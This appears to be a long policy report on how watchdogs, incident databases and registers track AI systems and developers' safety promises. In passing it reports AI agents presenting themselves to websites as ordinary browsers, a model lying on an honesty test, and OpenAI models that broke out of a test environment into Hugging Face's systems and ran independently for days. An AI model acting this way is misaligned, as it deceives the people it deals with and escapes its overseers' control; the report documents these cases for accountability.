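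The department otherwise waited for complaints, and it told Columbia News Service in 2024 that it had received none. The comptroller's staff tested the complaints system by calling the city's 311 helpline. Three-quarters of their calls about hiring tools never reached the department, and one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer. The department told the comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but it had barely looked for any.

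Wright and colleagues had read the law as giving the department no power to investigate without a complaint, but the comptroller concluded that it had that power and rarely used it. The department accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to use interviews and demonstrations of the tools. It declined to set up a process for finding breaches that nobody had complained about. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert to clients, describes a more aggressive department under its new commissioner, Sam Levine, though that will help enforce this law only if he turns to hiring software.

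### Buyers' contracts and opponents' lawsuits

Government purchasing records can reveal some of what a company sells to the state. For example, a tender notice identified Kainos Software as the builder of a British benefits tool. Government buyers can also attach conditions to their contracts. In July 2025 the Trump administration announced that federal agencies would buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and "ideologically neutral" (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025, *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*). A watchdog that obtained a contract with such conditions could test the product against them. But these contracts cover only a company's sales to government, and departments can withhold passages as commercially sensitive.

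Lawsuits can expose behaviour that doesn't appear in public documents. Comet, a browser made by the AI company Perplexity, can shop and fill in forms for its user. Amazon threatened legal action because Comet did not identify itself as an agent when visiting Amazon's website, and Amazon filed a complaint in 2025. Amazon can study its own traffic, but outside researchers can't. They would struggle to notice the practice, since Staufer and colleagues found six agents whose makers explicitly have them identify themselves to websites as an ordinary Chrome browser.

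Perplexity argues that an assistant fetching a page for its user works "just like a human assistant". Amazon has a commercial interest in who shops on its site and how, so a tracker should record the company's complaint as an allegation. Lawsuits are also a skewed sample of what companies do, because they tend to concern conduct that hurt someone who could afford lawyers.

### Cataloguing and testing products

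The AI Agent Index covers products that were publicly available at the end of 2025. Staufer and colleagues began with 95 candidates suggested by AI search tools, then kept general-purpose agents that could act with limited supervision and had many users or a prominent maker. Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields for each of the 30 remaining agents, using only public material and the makers' corrections. A second researcher checked every field.

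The researchers found no public information for 227 of the 1,350 fields (17%). The gaps were much worse on safety, where 135 of 240 fields (56%) were empty. Anthropic's Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields, while the agents from Manus and Moonshot AI had information in one each. The index uses "None found" when the researchers found no public information and "None" when they confirmed that the feature doesn't exist. This is a sensible way to handle the difficulty in the New York study. An empty field on safety testing means that the researchers found no published tests, though the company may have run some.

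The researchers did not run tests of their own, so the index can't show whether a safeguard works. Repeated testing can show this, at least for behaviour the public can observe. Dai and colleagues built AI Watchman to track what language models refuse to discuss. They collected 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 social issues, from gun policy to censorship in China. Every two weeks their program asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 and a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to repeat each page, then searched the replies for phrases such as "I can't repeat". The text of the pages stays the same, so a lasting change in the refusals must come from something the company changed.

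Refusals were rare overall, from 1.2% of pages for GPT-5 to 3.9% for GPT-4.1. On topics that China censors heavily, DeepSeek refused about 31% of pages and GPT-5 refused 0.4%. Some refusals had little to do with the page's subject. GPT-4.1's refusals usually cited the page's length, although the model repeated longer pages in other cases.

AI Watchman also detected changes that OpenAI had not announced. Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate on pages about Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%, while GPT-5's did not rise. GPT-5's refusal rate on abortion pages rose from 0% to 20% in the first week of September, when Texas legislators passed a bill on abortion medication. Dai and colleagues say they can only speculate about the causes. The timing is suggestive, but the abortion figure is based on two pages.

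A language model may also answer the same request differently on different days. When the researchers tested GPT-4.1 another 100 times on each of several pages, it never refused a control page about skilled workers, and it refused or evaded the page on abortion every time. But it also refused a page on anti-abortion movements 75 times, though it had never refused that page in the regular runs. At that rate, two single runs would disagree 37.5% of the time (2 × 0.75 × 0.25) even with no change in policy. A fortnightly run can therefore flag a possible change, but someone needs to repeat the test before treating the change as a finding. The abortion result for GPT-4.1 passes this check fairly well, since a model that now refuses or evades a page every time is unlikely to have repeated that page earlier by chance.

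### Tracking the promises of frontier developers

In their published safety frameworks, developers of frontier models state which dangerous capabilities they will test for and what protections they will add if a model has them. The Midas Project follows these frameworks through two trackers. Its Seoul Commitment Tracker records whether each company that signed the 2024 Seoul pledge has published the framework it promised. Watchtower covers later changes to the frameworks, as well as releases that seem to break them.

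Watchdogs can easily find changes to a company's policy with a program that saves a copy, fetches the page again later and marks every word added or removed. A person then has to decide whether the new wording weakens the promise, which is harder.

Watchdogs may even have to judge whether a framework exists. According to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, xAI published a draft in February 2025 that was mostly placeholders, and a fuller version six months after the deadline. Gallagher writes on behalf of the Midas Project, so her article gives the watchdog's side of these disputes.

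Some of Watchtower's findings are simple to check. xAI's fuller framework ruled out deploying a model that lies more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, the company released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9% of the time on the test. Both numbers are public. xAI replied that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding.

The case against Google relies more on inference. Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 it released a version of its Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on a difficult reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. A spokesperson told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied, then added that Google had carried out further evaluations. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation.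 Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on the newer model. That seems plausible, but outsiders can't verify it.

Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, released in February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause development if the company could not meet its own safety thresholds. Watchdogs that compare versions of a policy will almost certainly catch this sort of change. But a company that openly rewrites a promise before it applies has not broken it, so a watchdog that counts only violations would miss the change, which may be more important than a violation.

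The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, takes a broader approach in its AI Safety Index. A panel of outside experts reads public documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire, then gives each company letter grades in several areas of safety. No company scored above C+ overall in either of the 2025 editions. Unlike a checklist, the panel can mark down a framework that exists but wouldn't work. However, the grades depend on who sits on the panel, because two careful readers could disagree.

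The trackers also give different impressions of the same company. Anthropic had the most complete safety disclosures in the AI Agent Index and the highest grade in the AI Safety Index, yet Gallagher treats its conduct as the most important of her cases. These judgements are compatible because each tracker measures something different. The AI Agent Index records what a company discloses about a product, the AI Safety Index compares companies with an expert's idea of good practice, and Watchtower compares a company with its own past promises, so a company that never promised much will have a clean record there.

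### The GPT-5.3-Codex case

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and turned some of these promises into legal duties. Major AI developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. It must explain how the company will prevent catastrophic risks, meaning incidents that kill more than 50 people or destroy $1 billion of property, but the company still decides most of the framework's content. Developers must also report serious incidents and may not make misleading statements about whether they comply with their frameworks. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, according to Gallagher.

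The first public dispute came within weeks. On 5 February OpenAI published its safety report on GPT-5.3-Codex, a new coding model and the first it treated as "High" risk for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. According to Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has …*, a High rating is supposed to make OpenAI tighten its security, guard against misuse by customers and help others defend themselves. OpenAI must also protect itself against the model acting deceptively or unpredictably when staff use it heavily for internal research. The dispute was about this last requirement. A model that is good at breaking into computers could do a lot of damage from inside the company if its aims differed from those of its developers.

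OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the company's safeguards for internal use. OpenAI had monitored its staff's use of such models for five months, but it checked that use only afterwards, so the checks couldn't stop any harm. It conceded that this fell short of what a formal report on internal safeguards would need. In a note, it wrote that its framework's wording was "ambiguous" and "could give the impression" that every model rated High for cybersecurity needed the safeguards before internal use. OpenAI said it had meant to require them only if the model was also capable of long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods, and promised to make this clearer in future versions.

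The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework, and therefore SB 53, by releasing a model without safeguards that the framework required (Nolan, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, 10 February 2026). The group also argued that OpenAI could not show that the model lacked autonomy, because a less advanced predecessor had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks independently. It said OpenAI should have clarified the rules before the release if they were unclear.

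OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with SB 53. A spokesperson said the model had not shown long-range autonomy in proxy tests, and that internal experts had confirmed this. But OpenAI says in the system card that it has no robust test for this ability.

The Midas Project seems to have the stronger argument about the wording. OpenAI concedes in its note that a reader could take the framework to require the safeguards, and several outside readers, including Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, found the framework unambiguous. A court might still give some weight to what OpenAI says it meant, since the law leaves the drafting to the company.

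OpenAI's handling of uncertainty is harder to defend. It had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold for cybersecurity, but applied the rating because it could not rule this out. For autonomy, however, it treated the lack of evidence as a reason to leave the safeguards out. Yet OpenAI reports that the model's performance in simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and that American government testers saw the model make progress on difficult problems after tens of hours of work. This does not prove that the model could have sabotaged OpenAI's research, but if OpenAI had been as cautious about autonomy as it was about cybersecurity, it would probably have applied the safeguards.

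The California attorney general's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing state law, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. In July 2026 two later OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and reportedly operated independently for days. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said these models clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were. His point counts against OpenAI's position in July, but it can't show what GPT-5.3-Codex could do in February. In November California sued OpenAI, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable, as the Los Angeles Times (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*.

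### Undocumented conduct and rewards for paperwork

The Midas Project could make its case because OpenAI had published a rule, a risk rating and an account of its own monitoring. If OpenAI had left out the account of its monitoring, the group would have had little more than a suspicion. The group could not check whether the monitoring worked or what it had caught. The public system card summarises an internal report on cyber safeguards and omits details that might help attackers. That is a reasonable precaution, but it means outsiders have to trust OpenAI about what they cannot see.

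Watchdogs have the most trouble seeing how companies use their own models internally. The AI Agent Index excludes internal use, and AI Watchman can only query models that OpenAI and DeepSeek offer to the public. The public learned of the unreleased model involved in the Hugging Face attack when OpenAI disclosed the attack. Comparing company documents would not have revealed the model, because a framework describes what a company intends to do and a safety report usually comes out when a model is released.

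A second objection is that a company can raise this kind of score by writing more, without making its products any safer. In the AI Agent Index, 15 of the 30 agents came with a reference to a safety framework, but the makers of 25 disclosed no results from internal safety tests. Staufer and colleagues call this a weaker form of "safety-washing", in which companies publish high-level principles but disclose evidence selectively.

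Tracking promises can also discourage companies from making good ones. Gallagher writes that before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate, much thinner document for legal compliance, which sets out levels of risk without committing the company to particular protections. Its more detailed policy stayed voluntary. An auditor who checked Anthropic against the thinner document would probably find that it complied. New York's employers faced a similar incentive, because the city and the comptroller examined only the audits that employers had posted.

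Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy whom Gallagher quotes, sees the law's lack of detail as a strength because the technology changes too fast for legislators to set good technical standards. Gallagher agrees that legislators shouldn't write the standards, but wants independent experts to write them under government supervision, as happens in accounting. Until those standards are written, a tracker can at least distinguish between the existence of a document and evidence that a protection works.

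Documents are still useful because, under SB 53, a company can be fined for a false statement about compliance but not for silence about an unwritten practice. A numerical limit is better than a vague one because outsiders can tell when a company exceeds it, but companies can also aim to score just inside it. After the dispute over its coding model, xAI released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49% on the honesty test, one percentage point inside the limit. The score doesn't show whether xAI had made the model more honest or only better at the test.

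## How reports become entries, and how accurate they are

Turning a news story into an entry in an incident database requires deciding whether AI helped cause the event and whether the database already covers it. Human editors make these decisions at the AI Incident Database. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of 38 mostly high-income countries, uses language models for nearly all of them in its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor.

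### From news story to incident record

On 14 August 2026 the Australian broadcaster ABC ran a story about a woman who had agreed to let an AI scribe transcribe her first appointment with a urologist. The software made up a claim that she took illegal drugs, which went into her medical record. Five weeks later the story was in the AI Incident Database as Incident 1695.

Anyone can submit a story like this through a web form. According to *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), the submitter should enter the link, title, author, date and full text. The database stores this document as a "report", separate from the "incident", which is an editor's short summary of the event. In May it held 6,173 reports (McGregor, 2026, *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*), or about four for each incident.

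The editor then checks the story against five criteria. The story must describe a specific event and involve an identifiable AI system. The system must have helped to cause the event, and the event must have harmed someone or something, or come close. At least one source must support the essential facts. To judge causation, the editor asks whether the same harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. The scribe story seems to pass easily, because the software invented the claim.

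The case would be harder to classify if the doctor had spotted the mistake and deleted it. Atherton and McGregor count an event as near harm if something outside the system stopped it, such as when a worker cuts the power to a dangerous robot. They usually don't count it if the robot detects the problem and shuts itself down. A doctor's check could be an outside intervention or a normal part of using a scribe. The guide also excludes most errors that never leave a private draft, so two careful editors could disagree.

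Dangers that haven't yet hurt anyone go into a separate collection of "issues". A paper describing a theoretical attack on a type of model belongs there. The database normally excludes complaints that a chatbot is offline, even thousands of them, unless the outage did real damage, such as interrupting emergency care.

The editor also searches for an existing record of the same event. If the patient later sued, or a regulator investigated, the editor would add those documents to Incident 1695 instead of opening a new record. The same complaint from a second patient would count as a separate event. The editor could list it as a "variant" of the first if the system, cause and harm were all similar. If the second story didn't name the scribe, the editor would probably only link the two records, because nobody could tell whether the same product was responsible.

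To complete the record, the editor writes a title and a description of about 500 characters, using words such as "reportedly" where a claim is unproven. The editor enters the date of the event or, if that isn't available, the date when the harm began. The date of a lawsuit or news story is used only if there is nothing better. Other fields name the developer, the organisation that used the system, the people it harmed and the system itself. Editors should leave the developer out if no source identifies it, even if the answer seems obvious.

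Editors should revise, reclassify or remove a published record if later reporting undermines the claim that AI was involved. The AI Incident Database's *Apps and Summaries* page links to a public list of reports that may have problems. The editors don't investigate events themselves. Atherton and McGregor describe the database's contents as "publicly documented allegations", so a record can match its sources and still be false.

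### How the OECD's software sorts the news

The OECD's monitor begins with Event Registry, a commercial service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those that seem to cover the same event. The monitor takes the groups tagged with AI-related terms, about 1,000 a day. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes this process as of September 2025.

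A small language model, GPT-4o mini, first discards events that seem irrelevant. A larger one, GPT-4o, then labels each remaining event as an incident, in which AI led to harm, or a hazard, in which it plausibly could. The models then do the same for the individual articles, and the event gets the most common label. For example, an event first labeled an incident becomes a hazard if two of its three articles are labeled hazards. A third model, o3-mini, writes the title and summary from three articles and fills in details such as the country and the type of harm.

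Finally, the software compares the new summary with those already in the monitor. It turns each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, finds the ten closest matches, and uses o3-mini to check whether any of them belongs with the new event. If none does, the monitor creates a new record.

The weak point of the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* is that it adds articles to an event for only four days. The OECD warns that later articles are likely to become separate events. For example, a record dated 29 September 2026 concerns a lawsuit over the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. Editors at the AI Incident Database would treat the lawsuit as another report on the July incident. If the OECD's software also logged the attack when it happened, which seems likely, the monitor now has at least two records of the same event.

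The OECD does not independently verify the stories, and it warns that its monitor may contain errors. Its software can cover far more news than one editor and probably applies its rules more consistently. But the AI Incident Database's editors can check a confusing story against a court filing before they publish the record, while the OECD's models work only from press reports.

### Why one list is ten times as long

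By mid-September 2026 the AI Incident Database had reached Incident 1697. The OECD's monitor had about 18,000 records at the end of that month.

Much of the gap comes from hazards, which the OECD includes in its total and the AI Incident Database mostly puts in a separate collection of issues. Nine of the first 16 records on the OECD's list on 29 September were hazards. One was a McKinsey forecast that 11 million American workers would have to change occupation by 2035. Another was Bank of America's warning that an AI shopping agent made by Meta could take revenue from Apple. These records may be useful to policymakers, but few readers would expect a total for "incidents and hazards" to include them.

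The speed of the two processes explains most of the rest. The AI Incident Database added 148 incidents from May to July 2026, or 1.6 a day. The OECD showed a total of 19,027 in mid-November, about 1,000 more than at the end of September, or 23 a day. Some of those are probably the late stories that the software splits off.

Neither total measures harm. The AI Incident Database adds one to its total for Incident 1585, in which the chat platform Discord reportedly banned more than 8,000 people by mistake over harmless images. It also adds one for Incident 1485, in which a woman in Ontario reportedly lost $14,000 to a deepfake scam. Readers also can't judge risk from a count unless they know how much people used the systems, and Atherton and McGregor advise researchers not to present counts as safety rates without that figure.

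Both totals also depend on what journalists choose to cover. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) makes this clear in its title and tracks how press coverage is distributed across 14 themes. The AI Incident Database's *Initial Collection Methodology* likewise describes the database's contents as "public incidents" rather than all known incidents.

The OECD's total can even fall. One OECD page showed 17,629 records when the monitor's newest entry was dated 14 September, but another showed only 17,048 when the newest was dated 16 September. The OECD doesn't explain the loss of 581 records. It may have merged duplicates or deleted mistakes, which would be an improvement, but anyone charting the total would see what looks like a sudden fall in AI incidents.

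### Cases that resist classification

The AI Incident Database's editors have written about the events that fit their system badly. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues reviewed more than 750 incidents and two taxonomies, which are sets of labels that specialists add to the records.

Some events have no clear beginning or end. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Paeth and colleagues couldn't establish when the faulty components came into use. The harm continued long after the accusations because some children went into foster care. The database has one record for the whole scandal, but an editor could justify creating one for each family.

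Widely used products cause a different problem, because they can fail thousands of people in nearly the same way. If a translation program makes the same sexist mistake for everyone, there are too many cases to log individually. The editors created the variant category for such repetitions. The category works less well for car crashes, where reports often lack the technical detail needed to tell whether two accidents had the same cause.

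The editors also struggled with harm to society as a whole. Incident 348 concerns YouTube, which reportedly recommended videos about election fraud most often to people who already doubted the result. Although it is hard to say which viewer this harmed, Paeth and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the database took a broad view and included such cases. The 2026 guide is stricter and treats a statistical pattern as an issue until someone can identify particular events behind it, so Incident 348 might not qualify as an incident today.

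The facts are often unavailable. A journalist rarely knows which version of a model was running, and its developer may not have kept the logs. Even complete records might not show whether the harm would have happened without the AI. The Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy handles this uncertainty fairly well. It describes what a system was for, how it worked and why it failed, marks each label as "known" or "potential", and keeps the passage of text that supports it. But it is designed for technical failures, so it is of little use for a deepfake scam in which the software worked as the scammer intended.

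The other taxonomy, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, separates tangible harm, such as an injury, from intangible harm, such as a violation of rights. Its designers repeatedly revised the definitions and examples, but the people applying them still didn't always agree. By early 2025, specialists had applied this taxonomy to 214 incidents and the first to 188. Each covered less than 30% of the database, so a researcher using either one to study trends would be missing most of the records.

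Language models could fill in the rest. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) uses them to label the database's records under five taxonomies. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot that compared eight models with two expert reviewers. MIT reports that its software's labels match the experts' consensus about as well as two experts' labels match each other. That is good enough for many purposes, but if experts often disagree about a type of harm, software that only matches their level of agreement will also be unreliable on it.

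Poor labels can also make records in a database hard to find. *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?* (Ledford, 2025) describes a search of both trackers for incidents affecting workers, made in August 2024, before the OECD adopted its current process. The OECD's "workers" label returned 600 American incidents and hazards, but it covered both people whose jobs AI had changed and engineers under pressure to build AI. The AI Incident Database had no such label, so Ledford searched 721 incidents by keyword and read the results. All six incidents that matched "scheduling" concerned labour, but only 11 of the 33 that matched "compensation" did. The final set had 57 incidents, and a trade union official with only a few hours to search would probably have found fewer.

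McGregor (2026) writes in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that after eight years the database "still constantly refines" how it decides what to include. This is sensible when the technology is new, but records from 2021 and 2026 may have met different criteria.

### How the past keeps changing

Two delays separate an event from its entry. The press may take months to learn of it, and the editors may take years to add it. The database has a public chart of the first delay, which is called reporting lag and defined as the time between an incident and its first published report.

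AI's role in an incident can take a long time to become public. On 1 October 2024, three young boys were attacked with a knife in Zürich. The attacker reportedly used ChatGPT to plan the attack. This seems to have become public only through the indictment, shortly before the trial in September 2026, so editors could not have recorded the attack as an AI incident much earlier.

Incident 1690 shows the second delay. A Kansas television station reported in October 2022 that a police lieutenant had used licence-plate readers to follow his estranged wife. The database listed the story in September 2026, almost four years later. The reporting-lag chart doesn't show this kind of delay, because the press covered the case promptly.

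Old cases like this make up a large part of the database's recent growth. Of the first 122 incidents the editors added between May and July 2026, 47 were from before 2026, including one from 2020. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025), which charts the database's totals by year, warns that the figures for past years keep changing. The count for the most recent year in any such chart will almost always look too low.

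Some of the older cases came from searches outside the English-language press. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, describes searching news and fact-checking sites in the Balkans and south-eastern Europe between February and April for incidents the database had missed. The searches turned up a Croatian case from 2023 involving a fake video of the footballer Luka Modrić, and Bulgarian advertisements from 2024 that used manipulated videos of well-known people to sell remedies for joint pain.

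Over the next three months, Atherton searched back through the Kosovan press. At least 15 of the 148 new incidents concerned Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs, because they partly reflect what an editor chose to research. Many other small countries would probably show similar clusters if someone searched their newspapers as carefully.

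### How entries go wrong

Some errors come from the source. Many of the database's records concern images that someone believes to be AI-generated, and such beliefs are often wrong. In Incident 1495, xAI's chatbot Grok reportedly labelled a genuine video of the Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu as a deepfake. If a newspaper had repeated that label, an editor might have recorded a deepfake that never existed. Atherton and McGregor therefore advise editors not to state as fact that something is AI-generated if the only evidence is a detection tool.

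Other entries were accurate when written but are now out of date. This is a bigger problem for inventories than for incident databases, which record past events, because a deployment can end at any time, for example when a police force cancels a contract. A correct entry on face recognition in the Atlas of Surveillance can become false when a city bans the technology. EFF says it can't exhaustively check the Atlas's thousands of data points. It last updated the data in October 2025. The methods page still calls the Atlas the product of "a year and a half of research", which seems to date from the project's early days.

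It is hard to judge from outside whether a register is being kept up to date. Public Law Project's TAG register, for example, listed 55 tools in both 2023 and 2025. The charity may have added as many tools as it removed, or made no changes. The Department for Work and Pensions withheld a list of AI tools in 2025, which suggests that there were new tools to add. A lawyer would learn more from a date on each entry showing when someone last checked it than from the total.

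A tracker may list a short trial as if officials relied on it every day, or keep calling a system a trial after it has become routine. Canada's visa-sorting pilots, for example, became routine. British Transport Police scanned more than 500,000 faces in a six-month trial at London stations, with one false match and no arrests, and then extended the trial. Trackers will need to recheck any entry for this system when the extension ends.

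Finally, a tracker may mistake ordinary software for AI. Incident 1376 in the AI Incident Database concerns an Amazon delivery van that got stuck on mudflats in Essex after its satellite navigation sent it down a tidal path. Drivers were making this kind of mistake long before the current interest in AI. The database's definition of AI is broad enough to include route planning, but many readers would not expect it to. The OECD's list includes a record titled as an "AI-powered" cryptocurrency scam. According to its summary, the scammers lured investors with fake AI trading bots, so the scam may not have used AI.

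### Paying for upkeep

Checking old entries is dull work that produces little news, and charities have trouble raising money for it. McGregor (2026), in *Funding the AIID*, argues that philanthropic grants are poorly suited to maintaining a database. The costs still rise as more people use it. The AIID site had more than 400,000 active users in 2025, and in November alone it sent out as much data as nearly 80,000 downloads of the entire database would require. In December, traffic exceeded what its servers could handle for free.

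McGregor seeks sponsorship from companies that help others manage risk and comply with regulations. In return, sponsors get early access to data and "direct input into the development of the database". These companies have an interest in good records, and taking their money is less awkward than taking it from AI developers. But they sell protection against AI incidents, so they benefit if the problem looks large, and some of their customers may appear in the database. The arrangement would be easier to trust if sponsors had no say over which incidents to include or how to describe them.

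To save time, Atherton and McGregor tell colleagues not to research missing details in an old record just because they are editing it. They prefer planned clean-ups that record the changes made, starting with duplicates and misleading labels and leaving punctuation for last. This is a reasonable use of a small staff, but it leaves many old records below the current standard.

### How to audit a list

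Outsiders may never have audited any of these lists for accuracy. The AI Incident Database, the OECD and EFF don't cite such an audit when they explain their methods. Ledford tested whether a reader can find relevant records, and MIT tested whether software labels records the same way experts do. Neither asked the organisations concerned whether the records were true.

An inventory would not be very difficult to audit. Suppose a watchdog lists 2,000 systems used by police forces (the numbers here are invented). The auditor first decides what counts as an error, such as the wrong agency, an abandoned system, a pilot described as routine use, or software that isn't AI. A computer then picks 200 entries at random. Checking only suspicious-looking entries would find more errors, but it wouldn't show how common errors are.

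The auditor asks each police force whether it uses the system, since when and for what, and requests a contract or policy to support the answer. Of the 200 forces, 160 reply, and their replies show that 16 entries are wrong. The error rate among the checked entries is 16 ÷ 160, or 10%. Its margin of error, at the usual 95% level of confidence, is

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

where p is the error rate and n is the number of entries checked. Here that is 1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 160), or about 4.6 percentage points. The true rate is therefore probably between 5% and 15%, provided that the forces that replied are typical.

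The 40 entries without replies may have a different error rate from the rest. The overall error rate would be 8% (16 of 200) if they were all right and 28% (56 of 200) if they were all wrong. The missing replies create more uncertainty than the sample size does, so the auditor should spend any extra money on getting those replies. Halving the margin of error would take about four times as many replies.

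The auditor should also record whether each incorrect entry was wrong from the start or went out of date. If 12 of the 16 errors were entries for systems that had since been abandoned, the watchdog would need to revisit old entries more often. If most were wrong from the start, it would need to choose its sources more carefully. The TAG register lists only 55 tools, so the auditor could check them all instead of a sample.

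Getting reliable answers is the hard part, as the tribunal in the Lotz case found when it questioned the Department for Work and Pensions, so an auditor should compare each reply with contracts and other documents. An incident database needs a different method, because the organisation involved may deny everything. The auditor could first check each record against its sources, then look for court findings or official investigations that establish what happened.

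### When an entry is false

A false entry can hurt someone who had nothing to do with the event. A company wrongly listed as the maker of a discriminatory hiring tool could lose customers, and a person wrongly linked to a deepfake could lose a job. Several titles in the AI Incident Database name people who have "allegedly" committed crimes. If a court acquits one of them, the title will still be true in a narrow sense, because somebody did make the allegation, but it will be very unfair unless an editor notices the verdict and changes it.

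The database is more protective of victims. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to describe the harmed group first, and to name a person only if the name helps readers understand the event or the person has chosen a public role. An elderly scam victim should normally stay anonymous. The patient in the scribe case told her story to a national broadcaster, so naming her is defensible, but anyone who reads the title of Incident 1695 too quickly will connect her name with drug use.

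Someone who finds a mistake can usually contact the tracker. EFF gives an email address for corrections to the Atlas, and Atherton and McGregor ask their editors to correct errors openly. People in Britain and the European Union can also generally demand that an organisation correct inaccurate personal data about them, although exemptions for journalism may protect some trackers. A company has no such right over information about itself, so it would have to rely on persuasion or defamation law.

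The AI Incident Database also lets organisations respond publicly to incidents, but *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), a study of 962 incidents, found that it had recorded very few official responses. McGregor suggests that companies avoid documenting harm partly because lawyers suing them could demand the documents. A company that says nothing about an entry may be following legal advice, so its silence isn't necessarily an admission.

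Even a prompt correction may come too late for some readers, because editors can fix the database within minutes but cannot recall copies already made. MIT and Our World in Data republish its contents in their own form, and thousands of other users may have downloaded copies.

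## How much the inventories miss

Nobody has a full count of the systems a government runs, so a register that lists 400 might cover nearly all of them or only a tenth. Judging coverage requires comparing the register with another source on the same government, and the other sources have gaps too.

### Official registers

Canada is a good case for comparison because it has a large independent register and a large official one. When Joanna Redden's register opened in April 2024 with 303 tools, the government's public list of algorithmic impact assessments had 18 entries. A spokesperson said the assessments were only for AI with a direct impact on people or businesses, CTV News reported. That is a reasonable basis for excluding software that tracks invasive plants, but it meant that the public had no official count of all federal AI.

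Canada's federal government published its first AI register in November 2025, listing more than 400 systems from 42 institutions (Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government*, 2025). *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries. The official total had risen more than twentyfold in 19 months. Most of the increase probably came from a broader rule about what to count, though departments also adopted new tools in that time.

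Subtracting Redden's 303 systems from the official 409 doesn't show how many she missed, because the two lists may contain largely different systems and about 15 of hers don't belong to the federal government. The lists also mix working tools with plans. Das and colleagues found that 44% of the official entries were in development and 39% in production, so only about 160 of the 409 were in regular use.

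The official register also shows clear signs of gaps. Only 42 of Canada's more than 200 federal departments and agencies appear in it. Some of the others are tiny and may use no AI, but in 2025 Global News quoted a description of federal AI as "a handful of projects in every department", or at least in all the medium-sized and large ones. Das and colleagues also looked for Chinook, a tool the immigration department uses in processing visa and study permit applications, and could not find it by name. The department may have listed it under another description, but an applicant's lawyer who searched for the name that critics use would find nothing.

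Canada's government describes this register as an early version for gathering feedback. In *Canada's proposed AI Register*, the law professor Teresa Scassa calls it "a pretty rough set of data" and a useful start. A second version is due by the end of 2026, and in June the government's *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment* recorded "substantial progress" towards it.

In Britain, Public Law Project's TAG register had 41 tools in February 2023, when the government's register described six. The official register therefore covered at most 15% of the tools on the two lists combined (6 of 41, if TAG included all six). The charity's total had reached only 55 in 2025, while the government kept publishing new records, so the gap has narrowed. A narrower gap is little evidence of coverage, since two lists of 55 tools could have every tool in common or none.

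American federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI for 2025. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the agencies for Congress, counted about 1,200 for 2022 in *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The two totals are not directly comparable, because GAO's count left out the Department of Defense and the reporting rules kept changing. In 2023, for example, agencies had to list every regression model, a basic statistical technique, however simple, but in 2024 they no longer had to. An agency could therefore report fewer uses in 2024 without switching anything off.

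### What auditors found

Auditors can put the same questions to every agency and usually get answers. In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 public bodies to list the AI they used, were testing or had tried in the past five years, and all 70 replied. *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), the court's report, lists 433 systems, of which only 5% were in the national Algorithm Register.

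The 5% figure makes the register look worse than it was, because it counts systems that were not in use. The court's full report in Dutch, Algemene Rekenkamer's *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* (2024), shows that of the 433 systems, 167 were experiments, 141 had ended, and only 120 were in use. The rules did not require agencies to register all of those 120. Still, even if all 22 registered systems were in use, the register covered only 18% of the systems in use (22 of 120).

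The court did not check whether the answers were correct or complete. It excluded military and national security systems, as well as officials' use of tools such as ChatGPT on personal accounts. Some of the bodies said in interviews that they weren't sure whether they were using AI that European law was about to ban. An organisation that doesn't know this probably can't give an auditor a complete list, so the true total is likely higher than 433.

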